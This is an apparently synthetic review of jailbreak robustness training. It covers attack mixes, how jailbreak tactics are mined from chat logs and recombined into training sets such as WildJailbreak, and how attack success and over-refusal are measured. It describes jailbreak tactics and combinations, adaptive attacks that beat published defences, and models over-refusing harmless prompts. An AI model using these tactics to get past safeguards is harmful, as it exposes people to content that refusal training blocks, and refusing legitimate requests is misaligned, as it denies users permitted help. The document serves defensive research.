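# Breadth and composition of the attack mix in jailbreak robustness training

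## What an attack mix is and what counts as an unseen attack

Companies that release large language models train them to refuse some requests, such as instructions for building weapons or help with fraud. A jailbreak is a prompt designed to make a model answer a harmful request that it would refuse if asked plainly. One common remedy is to collect jailbreaks and train the model to refuse those too. The attack mix is the set of attacks used in this training and the share of each kind. People keep inventing new jailbreaks, so developers care a great deal about attacks that are not in the mix. It is an open question whether a more varied mix protects better against those attacks, and whether variety gives any protection that a larger number of similar examples would not.

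### How models learn to refuse

A language model first learns to predict the next word across a large body of text. It learns to refuse in a later stage called post-training. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes two kinds of data for this stage. Demonstrations pair a harmful prompt with a refusal, and supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate the refusal. Comparisons pair two responses to the same prompt and label the harmless one as better. A developer can turn these comparisons into a reward for reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses, a scorer grades them, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more frequent. With either kind of data, the developer also includes ordinary helpful conversations, because a model that refused everything would be harmless but useless.

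This leaves gaps, and *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposes two reasons for them. The first, "mismatched generalization", is that pre-training covers a far wider range of text than safety training. A model may have learned an unusual text encoding without ever seeing a refusal to an encoded request. The second, "competing objectives", is that training also rewards following instructions and continuing text naturally. A prompt can make these goals conflict with refusing, for instance by dictating a cheerful opening after which a refusal would read oddly. Shah and colleagues point to evidence that harmlessness fine-tuning mostly changes the first few tokens (word pieces) of a response, which fits with how well attacks on the opening work.

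Adversarial training is the basic defence. It runs in a loop of two steps: search for inputs that make the model misbehave, then train the model to behave correctly on them. In the supervised version the developer pairs each attack with the response the model should have given. In the reinforcement-learning version the model answers attacks and earns reward for safe behaviour, and the attacker can be a second model that learns at the same time. In *GPT-Red* (2026), from OpenAI, the attacker model earns reward for causing a valid failure, while the models under attack earn reward for resisting and for completing their original tasks. (The robustness results there concern prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material a model reads, such as a web page, to override its user or developer. The loop has the same shape as for jailbreaks, but the results need not carry over.)

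### What goes into the mix

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) defines a jailbreak as a transformation τ that turns a plain harmful request P into a new prompt P′ = τ(P). In an attack mix, P supplies the harmful topic and τ supplies the tactic, a reusable way of disguising or framing a request, such as role-play (some papers call it a "strategy" or a "skill"). A τ that combines two or more tactics produces a composed attack. The same topic and tactics can be worded in any number of ways.

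The number of tactics per prompt deserves its own entry because combined attacks can be much stronger than their parts. Wei and colleagues tried three simple tactics on GPT-4, which were dictating the opening of the answer, forbidding common refusal phrases, and encoding the text. Used separately, the tactics worked on 22, 25 and 34 percent of 32 harmful requests, and together they worked on 56 percent. On Claude v1.3, the separate success rates were 0, 16 and 38 percent, and the combined rate was 66 percent. These models are from 2023, so the percentages are dated, but combining tactics can still make attacks stronger.

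Breadth is the number of distinct tactics and combinations in the mix, and volume is the number of training examples, regardless of their variety. Suppose two mixes each have 10,000 examples. One has 10 tactics with 1,000 rewordings of each, and the other has 1,000 tactics with 10 rewordings of each. A model trained on the first mix has seen a tactic such as role-play in 1,000 wordings and will probably resist another, but it has seen no examples of an eleventh tactic. The second mix covers far more tactics, but ten examples of each may be too few for the model to distinguish the tactic from the particular requests that came with it.

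With a fixed number of examples, adding tactics reduces coverage of pairs faster than coverage of single tactics. If 10,000 examples each combine two tactics, a mix of ten tactics could show each of its 45 pairs more than 200 times, while a mix of 1,000 tactics could show at most about 2 percent of its 499,500 pairs. The share of each tactic also matters, since a mix can include 1,000 tactics and still be 90 percent role-play. If an experiment increases breadth and volume together, researchers can't determine which one caused the effect.

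### Five grades of novelty

A held-out attack is one that the developer uses for testing and keeps out of training. That leaves open what is new about it. Suppose a mix contains two tactics, role-play and encoded text, and all its role-play examples concern weapons. A test could then differ from the training data in at least these ways, which run roughly from easy to hard for the defender:

| Grade | What is new | Example |
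|---|---|---|
| New request | The harmful topic; the tactic is in the mix | Role-play around a fraud request |
| New wording | The phrasing of a known tactic | The same kind of role-play with other characters and another setting |
| New combination | The pairing; each tactic is in the mix separately | Role-play in which one line is encoded |
| New tactic | The way of disguising the request | Splitting the request into harmless-looking pieces |
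| Adaptive attacker | Whatever the attacker finds after training ends | An attacker who probes the trained model and keeps what works |

One experiment shows the first two grades side by side. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024), in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, rewrote harmful requests in the past tense, as if asking about history. GPT-3.5 Turbo refused all 100 plain requests but answered 74 percent of them when the attacker could try 20 past-tense versions of each. The model had learned to refuse plain requests, so this was a failure on new wording. The researchers then fine-tuned the same model on 394 past-tense versions of 50 requests, each paired with a refusal, and tested it on the other 50. The success rate fell to 2 percent or less in three of the four training mixtures they tried. This second test was much easier because the tactic was now in the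 mix and only the requests were new.

If the past tense counts as a separate tactic, the original failure was a failure against a new tactic. No fact settles whether it counts, because the line between a new wording and a new tactic depends on how finely tactics are divided. A claim about new tactics is therefore hard to check without the list used.

Many tests on "unseen" attacks are relatively easy. *A Self-Improving Architecture for Dynamic Safety in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a system that learns filtering rules from attacks, and reports a gap of 0.00 percentage points between training prompts and unseen ones. The unseen prompts were the 260 left over after the training phase, so they were new prompts but not necessarily new kinds of attack. Even on these, the learned rules stopped only 68.5 percent. A separate check on the model's outputs caught all but one of the rest,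 so the 0.00 gap mostly reflects the output check.

*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) gives the clearest example of how much the choice of test can matter. Fomin trained simple classifiers to spot malicious prompts from a language model's internal activations and scored them by AUC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The classifier for Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.997 on held-out samples from the datasets it was trained on, but a pooled 0.912 when each whole dataset was held out in turn. The classifier could partly rely on recognising which dataset a prompt came from, for example by its formatting. A model trained to refuse could take the same shortcut, though the size of the drop may not transfer because Fomin tested detectors. Some papers do separate the two cases. *Rapid Response* (2024), on fixing jailbreaks soon after they appear, distinguishes success rates for "in-distribution" and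 "out-of-distribution" jailbreaks, although "out-of-distribution" can cover anything from a new wording to a new tactic.

Adaptive attacks are a separate category because no fixed test set can represent them. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tuned their attacks to each of 12 published defences, most of which had originally reported near-zero attack success. The attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the defences. Against Circuit Breakers, a jailbreak defence that trains on adversarial examples, they succeeded 100 percent of the time on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests. Not all defence papers claim robustness to adaptive attacks. *AlcaTRAz* (2026), which rewrites prompts before the model reads them, distinguishes an attacker who is unaware of the defence, one who knows that some defence is active, and one who knows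 the exact rule and optimises against it. Its experiments test the unaware attacker, and it explicitly claims no robustness against the one who knows the rule.

So the claim that a model "generalizes to unseen attacks" can mean very different things. A model that gives way to 2 percent of attacks with new wordings and 60 percent of attacks with new tactics could accurately be described as either generalizing to unseen attacks or failing on them. The easier grades of unseen attack are also becoming less useful as tests. In July 2026, OpenAI stated in *GPT‑Red* (2026), its announcement of the attacker model described above, that its latest models had already saturated the commonly used robustness evaluations.

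### Attack success rate and over-refusal

The standard measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attack attempts, or of attacked requests, that succeed. Suppose a model has an ASR of 5 percent against one attack, 5 percent against a second and 50 percent against a third. The average is 20 percent and the worst case is 50 percent. The average is the expected share of attacks that will succeed if all three are equally common. The worst case applies to an attacker who knows which attack works best and uses only that one. If training reduced the ASR of the two weaker attacks to 0 and left the third unchanged, the average would fall to about 17 percent, but this attacker would still succeed 50 percent of the time.

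An attacker can also try all three attacks on every request. The combined success rate is then between 50 and 60 percent, depending on whether the attacks succeed on the same requests. Wei and colleagues computed this kind of figure for 28 attacks on Claude v1.3. The average success rate was roughly 17 percent, and the best single attack reached 84 percent. For every request, at least one attack worked, so the combined rate was 100 percent.

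Whether one counts attempts or requests matters just as much. Chouldechova and colleagues stress that published ASRs generally count attacked requests, and that papers differ in how many tries each request gets. If one try succeeds with probability p, then at least one of K independent tries succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K. With p at 1 percent and K at 392, the number of tries in one published comparison, this probability is 98 percent. Chouldechova and colleagues also gave Llama 2 7B Chat plain requests with no jailbreak, 50 times each at a high randomness setting, and got at least one successful answer for 83 percent of them. They point out that some of those requests were not very harmful, so the figure probably overstates the attacker's success. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) reports that one attack on Claude Sonnet 4 had a success rate of 11.93 percent for a single try and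 44.00 percent over the permitted number of queries. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) sampled ten responses to each prompt, and nearly one prompt in five received both the lowest and the highest possible harm scores.

Another model, the judge, usually decides whether an attack succeeded. In a worked example from Chouldechova and colleagues, attacks truly succeed half the time on each of two systems, and the judge is 80 percent accurate on both. The measured success rates are nevertheless 46 and 60 percent, because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on the two systems. Small differences in ASR between papers are therefore very weak evidence of a real difference in robustness.

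Over-refusal is the refusal of harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones. An ASR is hard to interpret without the over-refusal rate, because a model that refuses everything has an ASR of zero. In the past-tense experiment, fine-tuning on 2 percent refusals and 98 percent ordinary conversations lowered the ASR from 74 to 24 percent and raised over-refusal on borderline but harmless requests from 3 to 6 percent. With 5 percent refusals, the ASR fell to 0 and over-refusal rose to 22 percent. With 30 percent refusals, over-refusal rose to 61 percent while the ASR stayed at 0.

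### Two expectations about breadth

The hope is that a broad mix teaches a model to recognise harmful intent. If the same request appears in hundreds of disguises and the right answer is always refusal, the examples have only the request in common, so the model should learn to look for that. Nasr and colleagues identify this as the premise behind training on diverse attacks, and dispute it. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025), in which attacker and defender train against each other, claims that the defender learns to counter "genuinely new threat patterns, not merely variations of existing attacks". Its evidence is that the defender came to resist attacks that had earlier beaten it, and that the attacks became more varied in wording and less predictable to the original model. Neither observation rules out patching, because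 a defender that memorised each new attack would also improve on attacks that used to beat it, and unusual wording can carry an old tactic.

On the patching view, training on a tactic blocks only that tactic, so a broader mix just blocks more of them. Claude v1.3 is a clear example. A popular role-play prompt that worked on 75 percent of requests to GPT-4 worked on none with Claude, and Wei and colleagues cite evidence that Anthropic had trained against harmful role-play. Claude refused even a harmless request inside the same role-play, so it seems to have learned to refuse the role-play itself, whatever the request. Other tactics still worked. Nasr and colleagues point to a precedent in image classifiers, where training on a fixed set of attacks did not generalize. Only attacks optimized inside the training loop gave meaningful robustness, and only against the kind of attack used in the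 loop.

*Jailbroken* offers two explanations for why jailbreaks work, which give some reason to expect that a broader attack mix will help against some jailbreaks more than others. If a jailbreak works because safety training didn't cover some of the model's abilities, a broader mix can help by covering more of them. Breadth may not help much against a jailbreak that works because helpfulness and safety conflict, since that conflict is in the training objective.

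An experiment could separate the two views by holding volume fixed, raising the number of tactics, and testing on new tactics. If training on more tactics teaches the model to recognise intent, the ASR on new tactics should fall without a matching rise in over-refusal. If it only patches individual tactics, the ASR should fall on the tactics in the mix but not on others. The averages would look the same under both views if most "new" tactics closely resembled one in the mix, and it would then take an adaptive attacker to find the difference. Breadth may also not be needed at all. *AttentionSwitch* (2026), a defence that rescales selected attention heads inside the model, rejected an average of 96.44 percent of attacks after training on plain harmful requests without jailbreaks, compared with 96.58 percent after training on three families of harmful examples.

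## Mining tactics from chat logs and recombining them into training data

A developer needs many tactics to build a broad attack mix, but those a small team invents will tend to resemble attacks it already knows. Jiang, Rao and colleagues (2024), in *WildTeaming at Scale*, instead mined tactics from ordinary users' chatbot logs. They then had a language model rewrite plain harmful requests using several of these tactics at once. They used this pipeline, called WildTeaming, to build WildJailbreak, an open training set of about 262,000 prompts with answers.

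### From chat logs to 5,688 clusters

The logs came from LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat, two collections of real chatbot conversations whose users had not been asked to attack a model. Jiang and colleagues took every single-turn conversation in which OpenAI's moderation tool flagged the prompt or the response. Many flagged prompts are plain harmful requests with no disguise. To filter these out, the researchers sent each prompt to Tulu2-7B, a small model with light safety training, and kept the prompt only if a safety classifier, Llama Guard, judged the answer harmful. Tulu2-7B refuses most plain requests, so a prompt that gets a harmful answer from it is more likely to contain a disguise. The filter left 16,854 prompts (the main text gives 16,850).

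The filter probably let through some undisguised requests, because a Llama 2 7B model that Jiang and colleagues trained on the original Tulu 2 data answered about 21 percent of the plain harmful requests in HarmBench. The filter also wrongly discarded every disguised prompt that Tulu2-7B resisted. The surviving tactics therefore come only from prompts that beat one weak model, and not every tactic in those prompts helped to beat it.

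The researchers then read about 200 of the prompts and listed and defined 35 seed tactics. The tactics, which include asking politely, vary in breadth. "Contextualizing the task" covers almost any story used to frame a request, while putting the request into JSON and putting it into CSV are two separate entries.

GPT-4 did the rest of the extraction. For each prompt, it wrote out the underlying request in plain terms, then compared the two versions and listed every tactic it could find, with an excerpt and a reason for each. It was given the seed list and could add a new tactic, with a definition, if the list had nothing similar. It identified 105,438 tactics in total, an average of 6.26 per prompt.

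Many of the mined tactics are the same but worded differently. To merge them, Jiang and colleagues converted each tactic's definition into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and clustered the definitions at a similarity threshold of 0.75, which produced 5,688 clusters. They used definitions because tactics with very different names often had the same definition. Some clusters contain tactics that earlier work hadn't documented systematically, such as putting a content warning before the harmful material.

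Clusters don't correspond exactly to tactics, though. One of the published example clusters is about playing a character that breaks rules, but it also contains threats against the model's existence, which most people would call a different tactic. Conversely, the clusters "fictional justifications" and "creating a fictional scenario to bypass the ai's policy" look like a single tactic.

Later users of the same material arrived at very different counts. Zymet, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming*, worked with 13,311 released tactics and clustered the ones that succeeded in one experiment into nine families. Hossain, Ahad and colleagues (2026) extracted 912 strategies from WildJailbreak. The number of tactics therefore depends on how finely one divides them, and 5,688 is the count at one setting.

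The overlap between the two logs is also surprisingly small. LMSYS-Chat-1M gave 2,526 clusters and WildChat gave 3,903, for a sum of 6,429. The combined run gave 5,688, so the logs share only about 740, assuming that the clusters from the separate and joint runs line up. Two logs of similar conversations should share more than that if most tactics are common. Users may have a great many rare tactics, or GPT-4 may often have described a familiar tactic in a new way and the clustering failed to merge the descriptions. Both are probably true to some extent, and finding out which matters more would require reading a sample of the small clusters.

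### Whether chat logs are the richest source

Jiang and colleagues ran the same extraction on existing jailbreak collections, prompts from automatic attack methods and public safety training data. They concluded that chat logs contain the richest set of distinct tactics. The chat logs yielded 5,688 clusters of tactics, and the runner-up, a collection of human-written jailbreak templates called DAN, yielded 510. But the researchers also analysed far more prompts from the chat logs (16,854) than from DAN (666).

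The table gives the number of clusters per prompt, worked out from their counts. In PAIR, TAP and PAP, a language model writes the attacks. The last column is explained below.

| Source | Prompts | Clusters | Clusters per prompt | Least to expect from WildChat at the same size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both chat logs | 16,854 | 5,688 | 0.34 | |
| WildChat alone | 8,981 | 3,903 | 0.43 | |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M alone | 7,873 | 2,526 | 0.32 | |
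| DAN templates | 666 | 510 | 0.77 | 289 |
| TrustLLM | 1,400 | 280 | 0.20 | 608 |
| PAIR | 400 | 162 | 0.41 | 174 |
| TAP | 398 | 149 | 0.37 | 173 |
| PAP | 398 | 118 | 0.30 | 173 |
| Three safety training sets | 500 each | 66 to 84 | 0.13 to 0.17 | 217 |

DAN ranks first by this ratio, and PAIR also ranks above the chat logs. The ratio is also unfair, because it favours small samples. In a large sample, most tactics in the later prompts have already appeared. DecodingTrust, one of the sources compared, had five prompts and five clusters, which gives a ratio of 1.

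The ratio does give a lower limit, however. Since returns diminish as a sample grows, a random part of a sample should contain at least a proportional share of its clusters. WildChat has 0.43 clusters per prompt over 8,981 prompts, so 400 of its prompts should contain at least 174. PAIR's 400 prompts contain 162. On this calculation WildChat is richer than PAIR, TAP, PAP and TrustLLM at equal size, and far richer than the safety training sets. DAN is the one large gap in the other direction. Its 510 clusters exceed WildChat's minimum of 289, but the true figure for WildChat could be well above the minimum. (All this assumes that the clusters stay the same when the sample shrinks.)

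A proper comparison would draw many random samples of, say, 400 prompts from each source and count the clusters in each sample. This may not need new data, because the expected count can be calculated from how often each cluster occurs. A cluster that occurs in a fraction f of a source's prompts appears in a sample of n prompts with probability of about 1 − (1 − f)^n, and summing these probabilities over all clusters gives the expected count. A tactic that occurs in one prompt in a thousand has a 33 percent chance of appearing among 400 prompts and is nearly certain to appear among 16,854. Plotting the expected count against n would also show whether a source has few new tactics left to find.

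Even with equal samples, the ranking could depend on the similarity threshold. A stricter threshold splits clusters and a looser one merges them, and the effect may differ between sources. If the DAN templates are largely variations on a few ideas, for example, a strict threshold would count many of those variations separately. The ranking is only trustworthy if it holds at several thresholds.

The other problem is the extractor, GPT-4, which worked from a seed list taken from the chat logs. In prompts from other sources, it may have found fewer matches and written more definitions of its own, which would inflate the cluster count, or it may have forced unfamiliar tactics into the listed ones, which would deflate it. It also seems to find tactics everywhere, as it named 1.82 per prompt in Safety-Tuned LLaMAs, which consists mainly of plain harmful requests. Running a second extractor with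 a seed list drawn from all the sources would show how much of the result depends on GPT-4.

A related claim by Jiang and colleagues is better supported because it doesn't depend on sample size. Chat-log prompts contain more tactics each (6.26) than prompts written by PAIR, TAP or PAP (3.93 to 4.68). DAN templates contain slightly more, at 6.57.

### Composing attacks from sampled tactics

In the second stage, an attacker model receives a plain harmful request and a random selection of tactics, each with a definition and sometimes examples. It is told to use as many of the tactics as possible while asking for exactly the same information as the original request. It may skip tactics that conflict and add others of its own. The sampled list therefore only roughly matches the tactics in the finished prompt, so measurements of breadth based on these lists will be partly wrong.

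Jiang and colleagues use two filters to remove failed rewrites. A classifier trained to recognise contradictions compares each rewrite with the original and removes those that ask for something else. A Llama 2 7B model, fine-tuned to judge whether prompts are harmful, removes rewrites so weakened that answering them would do no harm. In a test against the chatbot Vicuna-7B, the two filters together cut the average number of attempts before a success from 3.64 to 2.46, while the share of requests that eventually succeeded stayed at 95.1 percent.

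A 7B classifier may rate a prompt as harmless because the rewrite lost the harmful intent or because it hid that intent very well. The low-risk filter discards both kinds, including the well-hidden attacks that a defender would particularly want in the training mix.

To write the adversarial half of WildJailbreak, Jiang and colleagues sampled two to seven tactics per prompt from the 500 most frequent clusters, about 9 percent of the 5,688 they had mined. They also varied the tactic names and definitions within each cluster. The adversarial data therefore covers roughly 500 clusters, plus whatever the attacker models added, rather than the often-quoted 5,700.

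This choice is defensible because a frequent cluster is less likely to be an extraction error, and each tactic gets more examples. With even sampling, each of the 500 clusters would appear about 740 times among the 82,728 harmful adversarial prompts, compared with about 65 times if all 5,688 clusters were used. But the choice leaves out the rare tactics, which are the least likely to resemble anything a model has already learned to refuse.

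Adding more random tactics to a prompt doesn't seem to make it a stronger attack. Against Vicuna-7B, Jiang and colleagues succeeded on 39 of 41 requests with one random tactic and on 37 with six. This result alone would mean little because Vicuna-7B is an easy target, but Zymet and colleagues saw the same thing on a harder one. Out of 10,000 random attempts on Llama-3.3-70B, 1,830 succeeded with one tactic per prompt and 1,771 with three. Wei and colleagues picked by hand the three tactics that worked so well together on GPT-4 and Claude v1.3 in *Jailbroken*. Random tactics may just as easily interfere with each other. The better argument for random composition is that it produces many different prompts.

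### The four parts of WildJailbreak

To limit over-refusal, WildJailbreak has four parts, which cross plain and disguised prompts with harmful and harmless ones.

| Part | Prompts | How the prompts were made | How the answers were made |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful | 50,050 | GPT-4 wrote them for 13 risk categories | GPT-3.5 wrote refusals |
| Plain benign | 50,050 | GPT-4 wrote harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones | GPT-3.5 answered them |
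| Adversarial harmful | 82,728 | GPT-4 and Mixtral-8×7B rewrote the plain harmful prompts with mined tactics | Reused the refusals to the plain versions |
| Adversarial benign | 78,706 | The same two models rewrote the plain benign prompts with mined tactics | GPT-3.5 answered the rewritten prompts |

For the plain harmful part, Jiang and colleagues had GPT-4 write prompts from five handwritten examples per risk category, then removed near-duplicates and prompts that their classifier labeled harmless. They told GPT-3.5 to make its refusals useful, for example by warning the user and suggesting a legitimate way to reach the same goal. The plain benign prompts either use alarming words innocently, for example in figures of speech, or discuss a sensitive subject without asking for anything harmful.

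Because the adversarial harmful part reuses the refusals, GPT-3.5 was never given the disguised prompts, so they could not jailbreak it. Reuse also makes the target answer depend only on the underlying request, as the hopeful view of breadth requires. But the 82,728 disguised prompts come from 50,050 requests, an average of only about 1.7 disguises per request.

Hossain and colleagues did the opposite, combining each of their 912 strategies with each of 125 harmful requests to make 114,000 prompts. Because every strategy is applied to the same requests, differences between strategies can't come from the requests. However, 125 requests cover far fewer topics. The team used the prompts to train models that write jailbreaks. As a defensive training set, the prompts would make a good counterpart to WildJailbreak, because there are about as many of them as in its adversarial harmful part, but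 the balance between requests and strategies is completely different.

The adversarial benign part addresses the kind of over-refusal that Claude v1.3 showed with role-play. If a tactic appears equally often with harmful and harmless requests, training doesn't reward a model for refusing the tactic itself. The pairing also helps with another shortcut. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that their synthetic prompts carry the style of the models that wrote them and don't fully resemble real users' prompts. A model could learn to recognise that style, as Fomin's classifiers could recognise datasets. But the same two models wrote both the harmful and the harmless disguised prompts, so style alone is little help in predicting the right answer.

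The line between the two adversarial parts depends heavily on the low-risk classifier, which Jiang and colleagues used to remove low-risk prompts from the harmful part and to keep only low-risk prompts in the benign part. This filtering makes the labels cleaner but also removes many of the borderline cases, where a model most needs guidance. GPT-3.5 wrote the benign answers directly from the disguised prompts, so if it mistook a harmless prompt for a jailbreak and refused, the refusal could end up in the training data as a correct answer.

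### Learning which tactics to combine

WildTeaming chooses tactics at random, regardless of which have worked before. Zymet and colleagues kept the requests, the tactics and the rewriting instructions, and replaced only the random choice. Their method, Adaptive Instruction Composition, treats this choice as a bandit problem, in which a learner must balance trying new options against repeating ones that have worked.

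Each attempt starts with 500 random candidates, each made of one request and one or more tactics. The method converts each request and tactic into an embedding, compresses it to ten numbers and joins the numbers for each candidate. A very small neural network (2,201 weights for one request and one tactic) estimates each candidate's expected reward μ, where a successful attack earns a reward, and a variance σ², which is large for candidates unlike those already tried. The system draws a score for each candidate from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ² and picks the candidate with the highest score. Mixtral-8×7B writes the attack, the target answers, Llama Guard 2 judges the answer, and the network updates on the result. A combination that has succeeded can't be chosen again.

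A single parameter, λ, controls how much uncertainty counts. A high value makes the system explore and a low value makes it exploit what it has learned. These are the results of 10,000 attempts on Llama-3-70B with one tactic per prompt:

| Selection | Successes | Distinct requests among them | Distinct tactics among them | Average similarity of successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 876 | 864 | 876 | 0.262 |
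| Learned, mostly exploring | 1,552 | 1,321 | 1,414 | 0.265 |
| Learned, mostly exploiting | 4,500 | 1,052 | 2,933 | 0.352 |

The exploring version did better than random choice here, with more successes, more requests and more tactics at nearly the same average similarity. The exploiting version produced five times as many successes as random choice but used only about 1.2 times as many distinct requests, so most of the extra successes came from trying other tactics on the same requests. Zymet and colleagues infer that the targets are protected against some kinds of request but not particularly against some kinds of tactic. The distinct tactics are entries in the list of 13,311, which probably contains many near-duplicates, so the real increase in breadth is smaller than it appears in the table.

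Part of what the system learned on one model carried over to another. After training on Mistral-7B, the exploiting version succeeded in 25.4 percent of attempts on Llama-3-70B without further learning, compared with 8.8 percent for random choice and 45 percent for a version trained on Llama-3-70B itself. An attack mix made this way would therefore be partly tailored to one model's current weaknesses, and the developer would have to rebuild it as those weaknesses change. Zymet and colleagues did not train any model on their attacks, so their work does not show whether a tailored mix protects better than a random one of the same size.

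### Generating attacks without seed requests

Learned selection still rearranges a fixed list of requests and tactics. Diao, Mou and colleagues (2025) argue in *AutoRed* that rewriting existing requests always produces prompts close in meaning to the originals. They instead start from a persona, a short description of an invented person, and have a model with weak safety training (Mistral Large) write a harmful prompt from that person's point of view.

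To find which prompts worked, the researchers sent a first batch to six small models and scored each prompt from 0 to 6, with one point for each model that gave a harmful answer. They then trained a verifier to predict this score from the prompt alone, so they could sort much larger batches without querying the six models each time. They sent low-scoring prompts back to the attacker model for revision. Of 50,000 prompts that had scored 0, one round of revision with Mistral Large raised only 618 to a score of 5 or 6. The final sets contain 820 prompts with a predicted score of 6 and 6,342 with a predicted score of 5.

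The prompts are diverse by the usual embedding measures, and they work against larger models. GPT-4o gave harmful answers to 82 percent of the harder set. However, the prompts differ mostly in subject and setting. Diao and colleagues describe a consistent formula in which a professional asks a technical question in a realistic context and leaves the harmful purpose implicit. Healthcare, construction and manufacturing account for more than half of the personas behind the most successful prompts. The set may therefore cover a broad range of requests using only a narrow range of tactics.

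A small training test fits that reading. Fine-tuning Llama-3-8B on 2,000 AutoRed prompts paired with refusals cut the attack success rate from 70 to 0.4 percent on the harder AutoRed set, but only from 45 to 19 percent on ReNeLLM attacks, which nest requests inside other tasks.

It is also harder to tell whether AutoRed's prompts are really attacks because, unlike WildTeaming's rewrites, they have no original harmful request to be compared with. Llama Guard 2 classified the answers of DeepSeek's chat model as unsafe for 84 percent of the harder set, but the same chat model flagged only 8 percent of the prompts when asked whether they might lead to unsafe output. Diao and colleagues conclude that the harmful intent is well hidden, but a fair number of the prompts may be legitimate professional questions with sensitive answers. A model trained to refuse such prompts may also refuse questions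 from real pharmacists and engineers. General ability barely changed in the fine-tuning test, but that check does not measure over-refusal.

### Varying the attacker as well as the tactics

*Persona-Conditioned Adversarial Prompting* (Morasso, Hameed and colleagues, 2026) also uses personas but keeps a list of harmful goals and a list of 12 tactics. It builds on TAP, which searches for a jailbreak by growing a tree of prompts. At each step, an attacker model writes several variations of the current prompts, the target answers them, a judge scores the answers, and TAP keeps only the best prompts. The new method runs one such search per persona. Each persona gets its own small set of tactics and its own version of the goal, told as part of that persona's story.

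With Llama 3.3 70B as the attacker and GPT-OSS 120B as the target, giving the attacker both tactics and personas raised the success rate over 50 goals from 58 to 97 percent, and successful prompts per goal from 0.72 to 2.98. When Morasso and colleagues tested each addition separately, tactics raised the success rate by 35 percentage points but hardly changed the number of successful prompts, and personas added 1.42 successful prompts per goal. They conclude that tactics make attacks work and that personas increase the number and variety of attacks.

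The tactics result is more convincing than the personas result, because using six personas also means running six searches, which should find more prompts than one search even if the personas had no effect. Dividing successes by the number of queries helps separate the effect of the personas from that of the extra searches. With Llama as the attacker, successes per 100 queries rose from 1.3 to 3.3, so the personas (together with the tactics) did more than add searches. With Granite 3.3 8B, a smaller attacker, they fell from 2.8 to 1.2. The researchers also added a filter that discards prompts with a similarity above 0.75, the threshold that WildTeaming uses. It removed 35 percent of Llama's candidates and 44 percent of Granite's, evidently because a weaker attacker model writes much the same prompt for different personas.

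TAP's successful prompts relied heavily on role-play, while those from the persona searches used the listed tactics more evenly and often combined several. Morasso and colleagues turned 300 of these prompts into a training set whose target answers differ in kind from WildJailbreak's. Each is a refusal that names the harmful goal and the tactics used to disguise it, in the hope that the model learns to recognise tactics and doesn't just memorise prompts. When they attacked the fine-tuned models again with the same method, the results depended strongly on the model. In one pairing, the success rate against Granite 3.3 8B fell from 100 to 34 percent, while Llama 3.1 8B improved only marginally. The training set contained no harmless prompts that used these tactics, and the harmless half of the test came from a general instruction dataset, so a model that had learned to refuse every role-play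 could still have scored well.

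## What training on recombined tactics achieved

The training experiments in *WildTeaming at Scale* date from 2024 and used models that are small by current standards. They are still useful because Jiang and colleagues trained separate models on different parts of WildJailbreak and also tested them on jailbreaks from another source.

### Training mixtures and tests

In the main runs, Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, a base model with no refusal training. Their general training data came from Tulu2Mix, a collection of ordinary instructions and answers. They removed examples whose answers contained stock refusal phrases, because some of these answers began by refusing and then complied. That left about 300,000 examples. They added 200,000 from WildJailbreak, 50,000 from each of its four parts, and trained for two epochs.

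The three baselines were the original Tulu2Mix with its refusals, the stripped version with no safety data, and the stripped version plus three public safety datasets (HH-RLHF, Safe-RLHF and DAN).

The in-domain test has 2,000 attacks that WildTeaming generated from HarmBench requests. The requests don't overlap with the training data, but the tactics come from the same 500 clusters, and each prompt uses one to five of them. The DAN test has 300 prompts that put HarmBench requests into DAN templates, which typically tell the model to play a character without rules.

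On the in-domain test, the attack success rate was 60.4 percent with the original Tulu2Mix and 1.7 percent with WildJailbreak added. On DAN, the rates were 49.7 and 14.0 percent. The stripped mix is the fairer comparison because the researchers added WildJailbreak to that version, and its rates were higher than the original's, at 71.0 and 66.0 percent. The model trained with WildJailbreak refused 1.6 percent of 250 disguised but harmless prompts, the same as the model trained on the original mix. A 13B model trained the same way had slightly lower attack success rates, at 1.5 percent on the in-domain test and 10.7 percent on DAN.

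Jiang and colleagues kept only in-domain prompts that succeeded against at least one of several existing models, which probably makes the baselines look somewhat worse. This selection can't explain much of the fall, though, because 57.5 percent of these attacks still succeeded against a new model trained only on WildJailbreak's plain prompts.

### The gap between 1.7 and 14.0 percent

Compared with the stripped mix, WildJailbreak reduced successful attacks by about 98 percent on the in-domain test and 79 percent on DAN. The protection therefore extends to prompts that other people wrote, but it works less well on them. The in-domain result alone would have greatly overstated the protection.

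DAN is also a fairly easy test of generalization. Its templates circulated publicly, so chatbot users could have pasted them or close variants into the logs that Jiang and colleagues mined. The mined tactics certainly include playing a character without rules. The classifier that filtered WildJailbreak was also trained on DAN prompts. The DAN test therefore mostly tests new wordings and combinations, and the 14.0 percent result doesn't show how the model would handle a new tactic.

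Some of the gap may come from differences in the requests tested rather than from disguise. The main HarmBench result after WildJailbreak training, a 3.1 percent success rate on plain requests, covers only the "standard" category. The rate is 9.1 percent when copyright and context-dependent requests are included, and copyright requests alone succeeded 20 percent of the time. The in-domain attacks use standard requests. Jiang and colleagues don't specify which categories the DAN test uses. If it includes copyright requests, some of the successful attacks may have used requests that the model would have answered without any jailbreak.

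Separate runs show that the public-safety baseline's respectable score of 27.3 percent on DAN came entirely from the DAN data in its training mix. A model trained on DAN without the other two datasets also scored 27.3 percent, and a model trained on only the other two scored 71.0 percent.

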